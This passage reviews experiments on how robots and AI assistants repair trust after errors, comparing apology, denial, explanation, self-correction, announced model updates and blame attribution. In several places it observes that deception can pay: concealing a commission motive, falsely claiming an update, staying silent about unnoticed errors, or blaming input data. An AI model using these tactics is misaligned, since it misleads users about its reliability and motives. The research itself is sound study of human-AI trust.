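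The messages had no detectable effect on whether people went on sharing their coins, the experiment's closest measure of tolerance. What the robot had done mattered much more. In the silent groups, 61% of players kept their coins in the final round if the robot had been keeping its own, compared with 22% if it had been finding none. But the test for an effect of the messages was weak. The groups had only 14 to 28 members, and the number of data points implies that the analysis included the first four rounds, before players had seen the robot fail.

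### Does the rule for people hold for machines?

The accountant experiments suggest that people should apologise for incompetence, but deny dishonesty if their guilt is in doubt. Research on machines gives some support for apologising for incompetence, but there is little good evidence for denying dishonesty.

In *But You Shouldn't Blame Me*, Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025) compared how 330 Americans and 368 South Koreans reacted to robots' performance failures. The robots made errors of logic (reasoning), semantics (meaning) or syntax (form). They then either apologised and accepted the blame, apologised but blamed an outside cause, denied the failure, or offered no repair. With 1,770 observations, the study is one of the larger comparisons in the field.

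Failures of every kind did more damage among the Koreans, who also took a less charitable view of what had caused them. But the machine's reactions to its failures had much the same effect in both countries. The notable exception was syntax failures, after which Koreans responded significantly better to an apology that accepted the blame than to a denial. Zhang and Kyong Lee link that preference to Korean norms about how people should repair trust.

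*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Participants felt more discomfort after a denial than after an apology or compensation, for both integrity and competence violations. This is a reason not to tell a robot to deny dishonesty, although discomfort is not the same as distrust.

The pattern was different in Nagy's thesis, which De Graaf also supervised. After a competence violation in the online coin game, discomfort averaged 2.69 for denial and 2.65 for apology, but 1.76 for silence and 1.63 for compensation. In the laboratory, apology had caused less discomfort than denial. Four apologies in a few minutes from a robot that never improves might well feel "awkward", which was one of the words on the discomfort scale.

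Sebo and colleagues' 2019 spaceship game is the best-known early test of the rule, but later researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Nagy cites it as evidence that denial suits integrity violations, whereas *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* says that apology worked best. The players' behaviour supports the second reading, since they were most likely to retaliate when the robot gloated about breaking its promise and then denied everything.

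The coin game offers some support for the rule. When the robot had kept its coins, people were more willing to collaborate again after a denial (3.07) than after an apology (1.77), and their moral trust was higher too. When it had failed to find any coins, the two responses worked about equally well. But the effect of denying rather than apologising did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two kinds of violation, and only 14 people in the final sample heard a denial after the robot had kept its coins.

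Nagy excluded people who could not correctly say what the robot had done with its coins in the last two rounds. This cut the group that heard a denial after an integrity violation from 21 people to 14, a loss of a third, while no other group lost more than about 15%. Nagy assumed that the excluded people hadn't been paying attention, but anyone who believed the robot's claim to have contributed might also have given the wrong answer. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the people whom the denial had convinced. If so, the experiment understates how well a denial can work on those who believe it.

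The 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues found no differences between human and robotic partners. This gives little support to one possible explanation for the weak evidence, that people judge machines and humans by different standards.

A likelier reason is that the robot experiments left too little doubt about what happened. In the coin game, the screen showed that the robot had kept its coins, and then the robot denied it. In the spaceship game, the robot had just celebrated. Denial worked for the accountant mainly when people had only an accusation to go on. A fair test with a machine would need the same uncertainty, for example when someone accuses a booking assistant of choosing a hotel for the commission. None of these experiments included such a case.

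Denial had little effect on what people did in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*. In that experiment, 60 people guided a Pepper robot through a fabric maze in the next room, watching through its camera. At each junction the robot recommended a direction, and some of its recommendations led to dead ends. It then blamed its sensors and the many walls, promised to do better, or insisted that its sensor readings had been correct.

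Over the whole game, people followed about 88% of the recommendations from the robot that explained its mistakes, 85% of those from the robot that denied them and 83% of those from the robot that made promises. The robot's reaction alone had no significant effect on these rates. People took about a quarter of a second longer to decide with the denying robot than with the explaining one, which may reflect some hesitation.

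The researchers concluded that all three reactions work, partly because 53 of the 60 participants said that the robot had regained their trust. But no robot stayed silent, so trust might have recovered just as well without any message. Participants also had little other information to judge the robot by, since they could see only what was in front of it. When the team asked 50 other people beforehand how a robot should win back trust after such a mistake, the three most popular answers were explanation, promise and denial, ahead of apology. People might want a different response after an error more serious than a wrong turn.

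### Owning up against saying nothing

Two experiments from 2026 give clearer support for admitting mistakes. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) is the closer of the two to everyday use of an AI agent. Participants built LEGO cars by following instructions from a chat assistant running on a large language model. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it said nothing.

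The other study, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), suggests that the benefit depends on the error. In it, 54 people solved six tangram puzzles, which are made of flat geometric pieces, with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. The robot failed in three of the six. It either froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to pick up a piece and kept moving as if it were holding one. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first.

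Each participant saw all three of the robot's reactions. After one failure, it continued without comment. After another, it apologised vaguely, saying that something might have gone wrong and asking the participant to fix any problems. After the third, it named the fault, apologised and, if a piece was missing or in the wrong place, corrected the error.

When the robot failed to pick up a piece or put one in the wrong place, both apologies led to significantly higher trust than silence. After a freeze, trust did not differ significantly between the three reactions. That seems reasonable, since a freeze ends by itself and leaves the puzzle intact. A misplaced piece stays there until somebody moves it, and the participant has to work out whether the robot has detected the error.

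The experimenters had also told participants that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes and would try to correct those it fully recognised. Participants could therefore take silence as a sign that it had missed the problem, and an apology as a sign that it had noticed. Noticing errors is a better reason to trust an agent than regret alone, because people don't have to check everything it does if it reliably catches and flags most of its mistakes.

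*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same people's trust in a robot at the outset and then after a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short period of reflection. Ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly after the apology, but ratings of its competence recovered only in part. This resembles the human experiments, where an apology for incompetence did more for the accountant's perceived honesty than for her perceived skill. Everyone went through the same sequence, so time alone may account for some of the recovery.

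*The Robot That Showed Remorse* tested how people responded when a small humanoid robot called Nao misheard them and then apologised with a display of remorse, apologised without one, or did not apologise. The kind of apology had no significant effect on what people believed about the robot and a barely significant effect on their behaviour. The sample was small, which the researchers list as a limitation, so the result is compatible with a useful effect or with none.

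### Soon after the mistake, or just before the next decision

Klein and colleagues also varied when the assistant told people about its mistakes, and earlier messages tended to work better. Nagy cites similar advice from research on robots' apologies. But an older, often cited experiment, a simulated evacuation that Robinette and colleagues ran in 2015, seems to point the other way. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* notes that the robot's attempts to repair trust immediately after its mistake were not effective. The robot did better when it waited until the emergency, when it was asking people to follow it again.

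These results may be less contradictory than they look. In the evacuation, an immediate apology came well before people had to decide whether to follow the robot. Someone building a LEGO car needs the next instruction almost at once, so an early message is still fresh when they decide whether to trust that instruction. The effect of a message may depend on how soon the next decision follows it rather than on how soon it follows the error. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the two delays separately.

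*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation given during the violation itself. In the experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game in which some fires took both the player and a robot to put out. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot refused. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both versions, it became available again after 30 seconds.

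At first the explanation made little difference. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who got the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who got the explanation. By the end of the game, trust had risen to 6.21 in the first group and 7.89 in the second, so players regained about 51% of their lost trust without an explanation and 98% with one. Researchers who measured trust only straight after the refusal would probably have concluded that explaining it was useless.

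Webb and colleagues suggest that players reacted emotionally to the refusal and only later considered the reason. Alternatively, the explanation may have become more believable once the robot came back and started helping again. Players who had heard only "I'm busy" would have had less idea whether it would refuse again.

A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Trust fell by 6.35 points with the curt message and by 5.79 with the explanation. These drops are almost the same size, and with 19 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Webb and colleagues still take the result as further support for explaining, because only the drop with the curt message was statistically significant. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes mainly from the single question that players answered during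 the game.

The robot also had an unusually good excuse, because it had made no error and was helping someone who needed it more. In a literature review, Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that robot research had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one human teammate to serve another. The firefighting game comes close to that case. It shows that a good reason can repair the damage from a refusal, but an assistant that misread a date has no such reason to give.

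### Why the experiments disagree

Small samples explain some of the conflict between these results, but the experiments also differ in what they counted as "saying nothing" and in how the robot behaved afterwards. The table lists four experiments that compared a reaction with silence or, in one case, with a curt message.

| Experiment | What the comparison group got | What the robot did next | Result |
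|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in a house search (Kox and colleagues, 2022) | No message after a wrong all-clear | Led people into no further hazard | Apology raised trust more than silence among civilians, but not among soldiers |
| Coin game (Nagy) | No message after the scores appeared | Failed again in every remaining round | Apology did not raise trust and lowered perceived honesty |
| Tangram puzzles (Tabatabaei and colleagues) | A robot that carried on as if nothing were wrong | Solved a puzzle without failing before its next failure | Apology beat silence after two of the three failures |
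| Firefighting (Webb and colleagues) | "I'm busy" | Became available again after 30 seconds | Explanation beat the curt message by the end of the game |

Silence differed from case to case. The drone's silence could mean that it had nothing to add. The tangram robot's silence looked more like a failure to notice the error, which is a second fault. The firefighting game used a curt message instead of silence, and that may have annoyed people more than no answer would have. A reaction will look more effective if the alternative is a robot that seems oblivious or rude, so the results don't all measure the same benefit.

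How the robot behaved afterwards may matter even more. The reactions helped in the three experiments where it then behaved properly for a while, and failed in the one where it kept letting people down. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported research in which no reaction fully restored trust after three violations. Later behaviour is a plausible cause of the difference, because an apology for an error implies that the speaker will try to avoid repeating it, and people soon find out whether that is true. But the four experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

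The stakes were low in most of these studies, especially the online ones. A player in the coin game could lose a bonus of $1.40. Nagy warns that people might react differently in healthcare or workplace tasks, but it is hard to say in which direction. People with more to lose might value an honest warning more, because it would prompt them to check the agent's work. They might also care less about an apology and more about whether the damage can be undone.

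Average results can also hide differences between people. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that people who are generally ready to trust were more receptive to apologies. Nagy describes an earlier study of a robot waiter, in which apologies worked better on customers who wanted a good relationship with whoever served them, while compensation worked better on those who mainly wanted the job done. Someone who uses a coding assistant as a tool may be more like the second group. If apologies work best on people who trust easily, they may do least for the users closest to giving up on the agent.

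## What the reaction contains: regret, explanation, correction

The apologies in these experiments differed in content. The coin-game robot only took the blame, while the tangram robot, in its fuller apology, also named the fault and corrected it. If only some parts of an apology help, the results of comparing an apology with silence will depend on which parts the apology contained.

*An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) lists six parts of an apology, drawn from earlier research. The table shows how an AI assistant might word each part after booking a hotel for 13 March instead of 12 March.

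| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Expression of regret | "I'm sorry about the hotel booking." |
| Explanation | "I read your date in the wrong time zone." |
| Acknowledgement of responsibility | "That was my mistake." |
| Declaration of repentance | "It won't happen again." |
| Offer of repair | "I can move the room to the 12th." |
| Request for forgiveness | "Please forgive me." |

A declaration of repentance amounts to a promise, which robot researchers often test as a separate reaction. People who apologise can often only offer a repair, but an AI agent may be able to correct a wrong booking before it sends its apology. It therefore makes sense to count correction as a further part of an agent's reaction, separate from an offer of repair.

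### What people value in a person's apology

Lewicki and colleagues reused the scenario of the job candidate who had understated a client's capital gains, and tested 755 people in two studies. In the first, 333 adults were told that the candidate's apology contained one, three or all six parts. They read a definition of each part but not the apology itself. In the second, 422 students read an actual apology of one to six statements. Participants rated how effective, credible and adequate the apology was. For half of them, the candidate had not known the tax rules, and for the other half, the candidate had knowingly broken them.

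Apologies with more parts scored higher. Acknowledging responsibility helped most, followed by an offer of repair. Regret, explanation and repentance came next, too close together for their order to mean much. *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*, an article about the research from the Association for Psychological Science, lists explanation among the three most important parts. The request for forgiveness came last, and Lewicki said it can be left out if necessary, according to the news site ZME Science.

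Each part of the apology helped about as much whether the candidate had been ignorant or dishonest, but people were less willing to accept any apology for dishonesty. This fits the earlier accountant experiments and suggests that better wording can't help an apology much if it admits to fraud.

The ranking has two weaknesses as a guide to trust. Participants judged the apology, not the person who made it, and a manager can find an apology adequate without wanting to hire that person. They also judged an apology for a wrong that nobody had done to them. Research by the psychologist David De Cremer and colleagues, cited in the Association for Psychological Science's article, found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. The first of the two studies is especially open to this problem because it measured what people think an apology should contain.

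Acknowledging responsibility may also matter less than the ranking suggests. In *The Components Of A Successful CEO Apology*, Hill and Boyd (2013) coded 25 CEO apologies for seven features, and 151 people rated how willing they were to forgive and trust each executive. Every feature except responsibility made a significant difference. The effects of seven features are hard to separate with only 25 apologies, so this is weak evidence against Lewicki's result. But Hill and Boyd asked about trust, which Lewicki's participants did not rate.

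Regret without responsibility can sound evasive. Cindy McPherson Frantz, a psychologist at Oberlin College, points out in Rice Business that someone who says "I'm sorry if I offended you" neither expresses regret for the act nor accepts responsibility for it. An assistant that makes a booking error and says it is "sorry for any confusion about your booking" also avoids apologising for what it did, since the traveller wasn't confused.

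### Sympathy, explanation or a bare "sorry"

Ashktorab and colleagues compared three of these combinations in chatbots: a bare "I'm sorry", an explanatory apology and an empathic one that focused on the harm. Each participant chose between every pair of apologies for each of three mistakes, making nine choices in all. In every case, a fictional user called Alice had noticed the mistake and pointed it out.

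In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, participants chose the explanatory apology in about 60% of the pairs that included it, the empathic one in 49% and the bare one in 41%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. These rates are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for people's reasons. The preference for explanation was moderate and depended on the mistake.

| Mistake | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Significant preferences |
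|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | The chatbot had overlooked a time-zone difference | Explanatory over empathic, and both over bare |
| Invented citation | It generates text from patterns in its training data without checking it | None |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving | Stereotypes in its training data | Empathic over both explanatory and bare |

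The differences between the explanations may account for some of this pattern. The time-zone explanation identified one specific fault, and a user could see how that fault had caused the wrong time and how to spot it in future. The explanation for the invented citation applied to everything the chatbot writes, so anyone who took it seriously would have to doubt the replacement citation in the same message. Such an explanation can still be useful because it gives people a reason to check, but it should lower their tolerance for further citations from that chatbot.

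After the stereotyped career advice, people thought the explanation sounded like an excuse. Across all three mistakes, people who rejected an explanatory apology mentioned excuses or shifted blame in 12% of cases and unnecessary information in 19%. People who chose a bare apology did so mainly for its brevity, which they mentioned in 61% of cases. A coding assistant that corrects dozens of small slips a day would soon annoy its user by explaining each one.

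Preferences also varied with what people wanted from a chatbot. Those who cared most about understanding and controlling it were more likely to choose explanations, while those who enjoyed chatting with it were more likely to choose empathy. Responsibility came first in Lewicki's ranking, but here people gave it as a reason in only about 8% of the cases where they chose an explanatory or empathic apology.

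These preferences are between kinds of apology, and the only chatbot that did not apologise was part of an attention check. The team recommends adding a no-apology condition in future studies, partly because some participants found the replies too long.

Every version also began with "sorry", so the comparison cannot show what regret itself adds. Better evidence comes from a study that used a computer game resembling a first-person shooter. An artificial teammate failed to detect an approaching enemy, then explained the failure, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and recovered more when the teammate also explained the failure. As in the firefighting game, though, a significant change in only one group does not prove that the groups differed.

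An explanation repairs less trust if it reveals that the error was a choice, as Kox and colleagues found in their simulated military mission. For example, an assistant that booked the 13th because the hotel pays more commission for that night would protect its reputation better by only apologizing than by giving that reason.

### Which customers carry on

Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche at TU Dortmund, a German university, looked at both trust and use in a simulated online shop, where a customer-service chatbot either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, compared four reactions with no repair among 357 participants. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* illustrates them:

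- In the apology, the chatbot says that it is sorry for its mistake and that the customer is right.
- In the question, it asks the customer to point out the error.
- In the local explanation, it shows how much each word counted towards its reading of the request. In the illustration, "jeans" has a weight of +0.78 and "cap" a weight of −0.13.
- In the counterfactual options, it offers buttons with alternatives for the customer to choose from.

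The apology, the local explanation and the options all left people with significantly more trust than no repair did, but asking the customer to find the error did not. The human-like reactions (apology and question) and the system-like ones (explanation and options) did not differ significantly in the trust they produced. Konopka and Wiesche also found that chatbots did better when they repaired the problem themselves than when they needed the customer's help. That seems reasonable, since a customer who has to help is doing the chatbot's work after already suffering from its mistake.

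The follow-up, which Konopka and Wiesche published in *Information Systems Frontiers*, also measured whether people kept using the chatbot. Among 261 participants, human-like and system-like reactions again restored stated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after the system-like ones. An agent's apology can apparently restore stated trust without being as effective at keeping users.

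The sample of 261 people could be part of the sample of 357 or a new group. Both have the same researchers and the same four reactions, but neither the conference abstract nor the university's summary links the two. Until that is settled, the matching results on stated trust should not count as two independent confirmations.

The three buttons may also have kept more people simply because they made the next step obvious, rather than because people understood the error or had forgiven it. They let a customer continue the request easily, while an apology leaves the customer to type it again. The reason hardly matters to a shop, but it matters when judging tolerance, because customers who stay only for the buttons might leave as soon as the buttons offer nothing they want.

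### Correcting the error

A correction can make people tolerate more errors without changing how much they trust the agent, by reducing the harm each error does. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant saves a traveller 5 minutes with every correct booking, and that each wrong one takes 20 minutes on the phone to the hotel to fix. The assistant saves time overall as long as fewer than 20% of its bookings are wrong, because 5 ÷ (5 + 20) = 0.2. If the assistant fixes its own errors and the traveller spends only 5 minutes checking each fix, the limit rises to 50%. The same reasoning applies wherever an agent can undo its mistakes, but not where the damage is permanent, as when an assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person.

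Between people, putting things right also makes regret more convincing. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) found that reparation was particularly important to how well people received responses to acts of prejudice. They connect this with costly signals, since making amends requires some sacrifice from the wrongdoer and is therefore better evidence of remorse than words are. An assistant that moves a hotel booking makes no such sacrifice, but its correction is evidence that it can find and fix the fault, which is probably more useful to most users than evidence of remorse.

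Who makes the correction may also matter. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 120 people. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk and then passed on a common health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage.

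| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Average fall in belief in the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally. But people rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy when it had corrected itself than when somebody else had corrected it, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. That is much larger than the very small average benefit of repair in the robot meta-analysis, although the comparison here is not with silence. Participants who heard Drew correct itself often took this as a sign of honesty. One person in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

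Sen and Lee also conclude that self-correction was the only one of the three that did not damage Drew's credibility, but their design cannot support this. Participants rated Drew's credibility only once, in a questionnaire at the end, so nobody knows how trustworthy they had found it before the error came to light. There was also no group in which Drew made no mistake, or made one that nobody corrected. If people would have given an error-free Drew 6.2, then making an error and correcting it lowered Drew's rating by 0.6 points, whereas if they would have given it 5.2, doing so raised the rating. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some people's trust did not fully return after Drew had corrected itself.

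The degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people analyzed, show that the comparisons of credibility also included only 102 of the 120 participants. The reported correlations imply groups of 33 for Drew, 33 for Dr. Kerry and 36 for the webpage, instead of 40 each, and Sen and Lee give no reason for the losses. The missing people probably don't explain the whole result. To erase the gap between Drew and Dr. Kerry, the seven people missing from Drew's group would have had to rate Drew almost four points lower, on average, than the seven missing from Dr. Kerry's group rated Dr. Kerry. A smaller difference could still have made the gap statistically insignificant.

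A more serious doubt is that participants may have thought well of any chatbot that had just given them a sensible account of spinach, whether or not it was correcting its own error. Whoever delivered the correction also explained the evidence. Dr. Kerry, who did this in the expert group, scored 5.59 for expertise, close to Drew's 5.52 when Drew did it. To rule out this explanation, Drew would need to explain another topic equally well in the groups where someone else corrected Drew's error.

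The result still supports the narrower conclusion that an agent does better to tell users about an error itself if they will learn of it anyway, and that users are no worse informed when it does.

Many errors never come to light, however. Drew's users had no reason to suspect the claim about spinach, unlike Alice, who could see that her reservation time was wrong. If nobody had corrected the claim, they would probably have gone on trusting Drew and believing the myth. An experiment with such a group would show how much trust an agent loses by admitting an error. It might well find that users trust a silent agent more, because they remain mistaken about both the spinach and how reliable the chatbot is.

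### Announcing an improvement

Correcting one booking does not show that the next will be right. People might reasonably want evidence that the agent has changed, and researchers often cite one experiment as proof that such evidence is more effective than words. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a cat, and others obscure, such as a markhor (a wild goat). The "AI" was a script, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes. It identified 80% of the items correctly in the first round of ten, 20% in the second and 80% in the third.

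Errors in the second round lowered trust from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale in the shape task, and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. Before the third round, the AI apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or said nothing.

The announcement worked best. Adjusted for people's earlier trust in the AI, final trust was about 0.7 points higher after the announcement than after silence in both tasks. The errors had lowered trust by roughly the same amount, and the announcement raised it above its original level. The published comparisons imply that, relative to silence, final trust was about 0.3 points higher after the apology, almost the same after the promise, and 0.2 to 0.3 points lower after the denial. Pareek and colleagues report a significant advantage over silence only for the announcement.

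Sen and Lee cite this as evidence that demonstrating improvement is more persuasive than promising it. But all five groups saw the same improvement, from two correct answers in ten to eight, and it restored only part of the lost trust in the silent group, which got nothing else. The most trusting group also got a message and a six-second pause that made the update look real. The experiment therefore shows that some words add a good deal to the effect of a real improvement, but not that improvement does more than words. It also can't show whether the announcement would have worked alone, because no group heard it and then saw no improvement.

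One possible reason "my model has been updated" worked so much better than "I promise to do better" is that an update gives people grounds to set the old errors aside. If the AI now runs on a different model, its mistakes in the second round are weak evidence about its answers in the third. A promise leaves the same AI in place, so its earlier mistakes still count against it. Some participants also doubted that an AI could make promises at all.

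People's reliance on the AI closely followed its visible performance. The odds that they would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar item correctly. An agent that handles the errors its users can see may therefore gain their trust on matters they can't check, whether or not it deserves that trust.

### One wrong booking, four replies

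The table uses the earlier example of a hotel booked for 13 March instead of the 12th. Each reply includes everything in the one above it and adds something.

| Reply | What it adds | What the evidence suggests this is worth |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about the hotel booking." | Regret | In the shooter game, trust recovered significantly only with an expression of regret. Chatbot users liked a bare apology least, though some chose it for its brevity. |
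| "I got the night wrong because I read your date in the wrong time zone." | Responsibility and explanation | People ranked responsibility first in a job candidate's apology. In chatbots, an explanation was the clear favourite after a similar time-zone error, and system-like explanations led to more continued use than human-like reactions. |
| "I have moved your room to the 12th." | Correction | It removes most of the cost of the error. People also trusted a chatbot more if it corrected itself than if somebody else did, but no chatbot experiment described here compares the same apology with and without a correction. |
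| "My booking software has had an update, and it now checks every date against your local time." | A change that should prevent a repeat | Announcing an update added about 0.7 points of trust on a seven-point scale when the AI's answers then improved. |

The gains in the last column can't be added because they come from different tasks and measures. Lewicki and colleagues found that apologies with more parts scored higher, but their participants were judging a single serious lapse by a job applicant. If an assistant gets a date wrong and has already fixed it, many travellers would probably be content with two short sentences that give the explanation and the correction.

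None of the replies includes a request for forgiveness, the part people valued least, or a promise that the error will never happen again. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a promise did no better than silence, even though the AI kept it.

The claim about the update is the hardest for a traveller to check. Pareek's participants trusted the AI more after hearing of an update to a model that did not exist. An assistant whose software had not changed could probably gain as much trust by claiming an update, until it booked the wrong night again.

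## Whom the apology blames, and how human the agent seems

An assistant that apologises for booking the wrong night can blame itself ("I misread your date") or something else ("the hotel's website was showing the wrong calendar"). Psychologists call the first an internal attribution and the second an external one. Between people, the better choice depends on what the apology is for.

In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) showed each of 189 college students one of four videos of the accountant's job interview, and this time she apologised in all of them. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When an Apology is Most Effective* describes the apologies. In the internal version, she blamed only herself. In the external version, she blamed partly herself and partly her former managers. When accused of incompetence, she said they hadn't instructed her properly, and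 when accused of dishonesty, she said they had pressed her to misreport the earnings.

Students trusted a woman accused of incompetence at work more if she took all the blame, but when the accusation was dishonesty, they trusted her more if she put some of the blame on her managers.

The second result is surprising because people have good reason to doubt that excuse. Kim and colleagues point out that someone accused of dishonesty has more need to blame an outside cause than someone accused of incompetence, but is less likely to be believed. They conclude that an integrity violation does so much damage that even a doubtful excuse can be worth making.

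The accountant never shifted all the blame, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have worked. Other evidence on excuses for dishonesty is mixed. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an apology gained trust in some ways and lost it in others, compared with an excuse.

### Why the cause matters

*The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) explains such results with the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory of causes. People judge the cause of a bad outcome on three dimensions: whether it lies inside or outside the party they relied on (locus), whether that party could have prevented it (controllability) and whether it will last (stability). The table applies these dimensions to four things the booking assistant might say about the wrong date.

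| Cause the assistant gives | Locus | Controllable by the assistant? | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I misread your date." | Inside | Yes | Perhaps not |
| "I can't convert dates between time zones." | Inside | No | Yes, until an update |
| "The hotel's website was showing the wrong calendar." | Outside | No | No |
| "I chose the 13th because the hotel pays more commission for it." | Inside | Yes | Yes |

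Locus and controllability mostly determine how much blame the assistant deserves. Stability matters most for tolerance because it determines whether the traveller should expect another wrong date.

The accountant's results make sense in these terms. Ignorance of the tax rules is a cause inside her, but she can fix it by studying, so admitting it needn't make people expect another mistake. People tend to regard dishonesty as lasting. The pressure from her old managers ended when she left the firm, so blaming it gave people less reason to expect her to be dishonest in the new job.

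Two experiments in *A cognitive process model of trust repair* support the claim about stability. After an extensive apology, victims thought the cause was less likely to recur, so they saw the wrongdoer as fairer and gave them more trust. The same sequence appeared when the wrongdoer offered compensation or made a structural change. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, announcing a model update may have worked similarly, by suggesting that the cause of the errors was gone.

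However, people may not assume that the internal cause of a machine's error can change. Most people expect that an accountant can learn the tax code, but whether a traveller thinks a booking assistant can learn to read dates depends on what they believe about software.

### When the agent blames its input

An investment game gave the first sign that a different rule might apply to machines. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021), 193 people made 40 investment choices in a simulated stock market, in five rounds of eight, with advice from either a human-like or a machine-like AI agent. After letting people down, the agent apologised and blamed either itself (an internal attribution) or an outside cause (an external attribution).

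The human-like agent repaired trust better when it blamed itself for its bad investment advice, while the machine-like agent did better when it blamed something else. Bad investment advice looks more like incompetence than dishonesty, and the accountant accused of incompetence also repaired trust better by accepting the blame. The result for the machine-like agent was therefore the opposite of the result for people.

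A 2026 study in the journal *AI & Society* compared an AI adviser directly with a human expert. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of the study, describes two experiments. Participants made either objective judgements, estimating weights, or subjective ones, scoring attractiveness. The adviser was accurate at first and then made one large error. It followed this with one of four reactions:

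- It did nothing.
- It gave a simple apology for the imperfect recommendation.
- It apologised and admitted a limitation, for instance that the tool did not yet support certain features in the image.
- It apologised and blamed an outside cause, for instance that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images.

After an error, people reduced their reliance on the AI more than on the human expert, even when both apologised. Weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards an adviser's answer, fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. For example, someone who guesses that an airport transfer takes 40 minutes and hears 60 from an adviser might normally move 70% of the way, to 54. After the error, they would settle on 45 minutes if the adviser was the AI and about 47 if it was the human. People's stated confidence did not show the same difference, so a study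 that used only a questionnaire would not have detected it.

A simple apology from the AI restored neither reliance nor confidence. Naming a cause helped restore reliance, but only in the objective task, where blaming the input worked better than admitting a limitation. In that task, blaming an outside cause also helped the AI more than it helped the human expert.

The difference between the tasks may come from what people expect of a machine. Reliance fell more steeply for weights than for attractiveness, which suggests that people are less forgiving where they expect an AI to excel. The same expectation could make an outside cause more believable. If software normally estimates weights well, bad data is a plausible reason for a bad estimate. Few people think better data would let software score attractiveness correctly.

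It is less clear that the two attributions differed in stability. An assistant that can't handle certain features will probably fail on the next such image, and so will one that has never seen similar images. If anything, the "not yet" in the admission suggests more room for improvement, yet the admission did worse. Perhaps people thought the AI itself was sound and blamed whoever had supplied the data. Whether blaming the data is honest is a separate question, which matters because an agent can give this excuse after almost any error.

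### What counts as outside a machine

The results of other experiments don't all favour blaming an outside cause. In the largest, reported by Chen, Luo and Yin in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, 512 participants in China imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil and getting an answer that conflicted with what they already knew. The doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little. It appeared either as a fictional doctor with human-like characteristics or in a standard ChatGPT window.

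People trusted the plain chatbot less when it blamed the user than when it blamed itself (3.49 versus 3.96 on a seven-point scale). With the human-like doctor, the two apologies scored almost the same (4.06 and 4.01). Chen and colleagues read this as showing that blaming the user works better for human-like AI, but a gap of 0.05 with about 127 people in each group could easily be due to chance.

This pattern conflicts with Kim and Song's finding that blaming something else helped the machine-like agent. The conflict is easy to miss because Chen and colleagues at one point cite Kim and Song as finding the opposite, that human-like AI does better when it blames something else.

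Two studies of robots add to the disagreement. *Sorry, it was my fault* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared an apology that took the blame, an apology that blamed an outside cause, a denial and no attempt at repair. Taking the blame worked better than denial but no better than blaming an outside cause. Denial after a competence violation did more harm than no attempt at repair. A thesis with the same title draws on 743 observations and concludes that attribution theory explains only part of the variation in trust.

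Webb and colleagues describe the other study, by Bai and Chen, in their literature review. A robot strayed from a person's directions in a navigation task, then blamed an external factor, its lack of ability or its lack of integrity, or gave no explanation. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed an external factor and least when it admitted a lack of integrity.

| Experiment | Blame inside the agent | Blame outside the agent | Which repaired trust better |
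|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Song | The agent itself | An external cause | Inside for a human-like agent, outside for a machine-like one |
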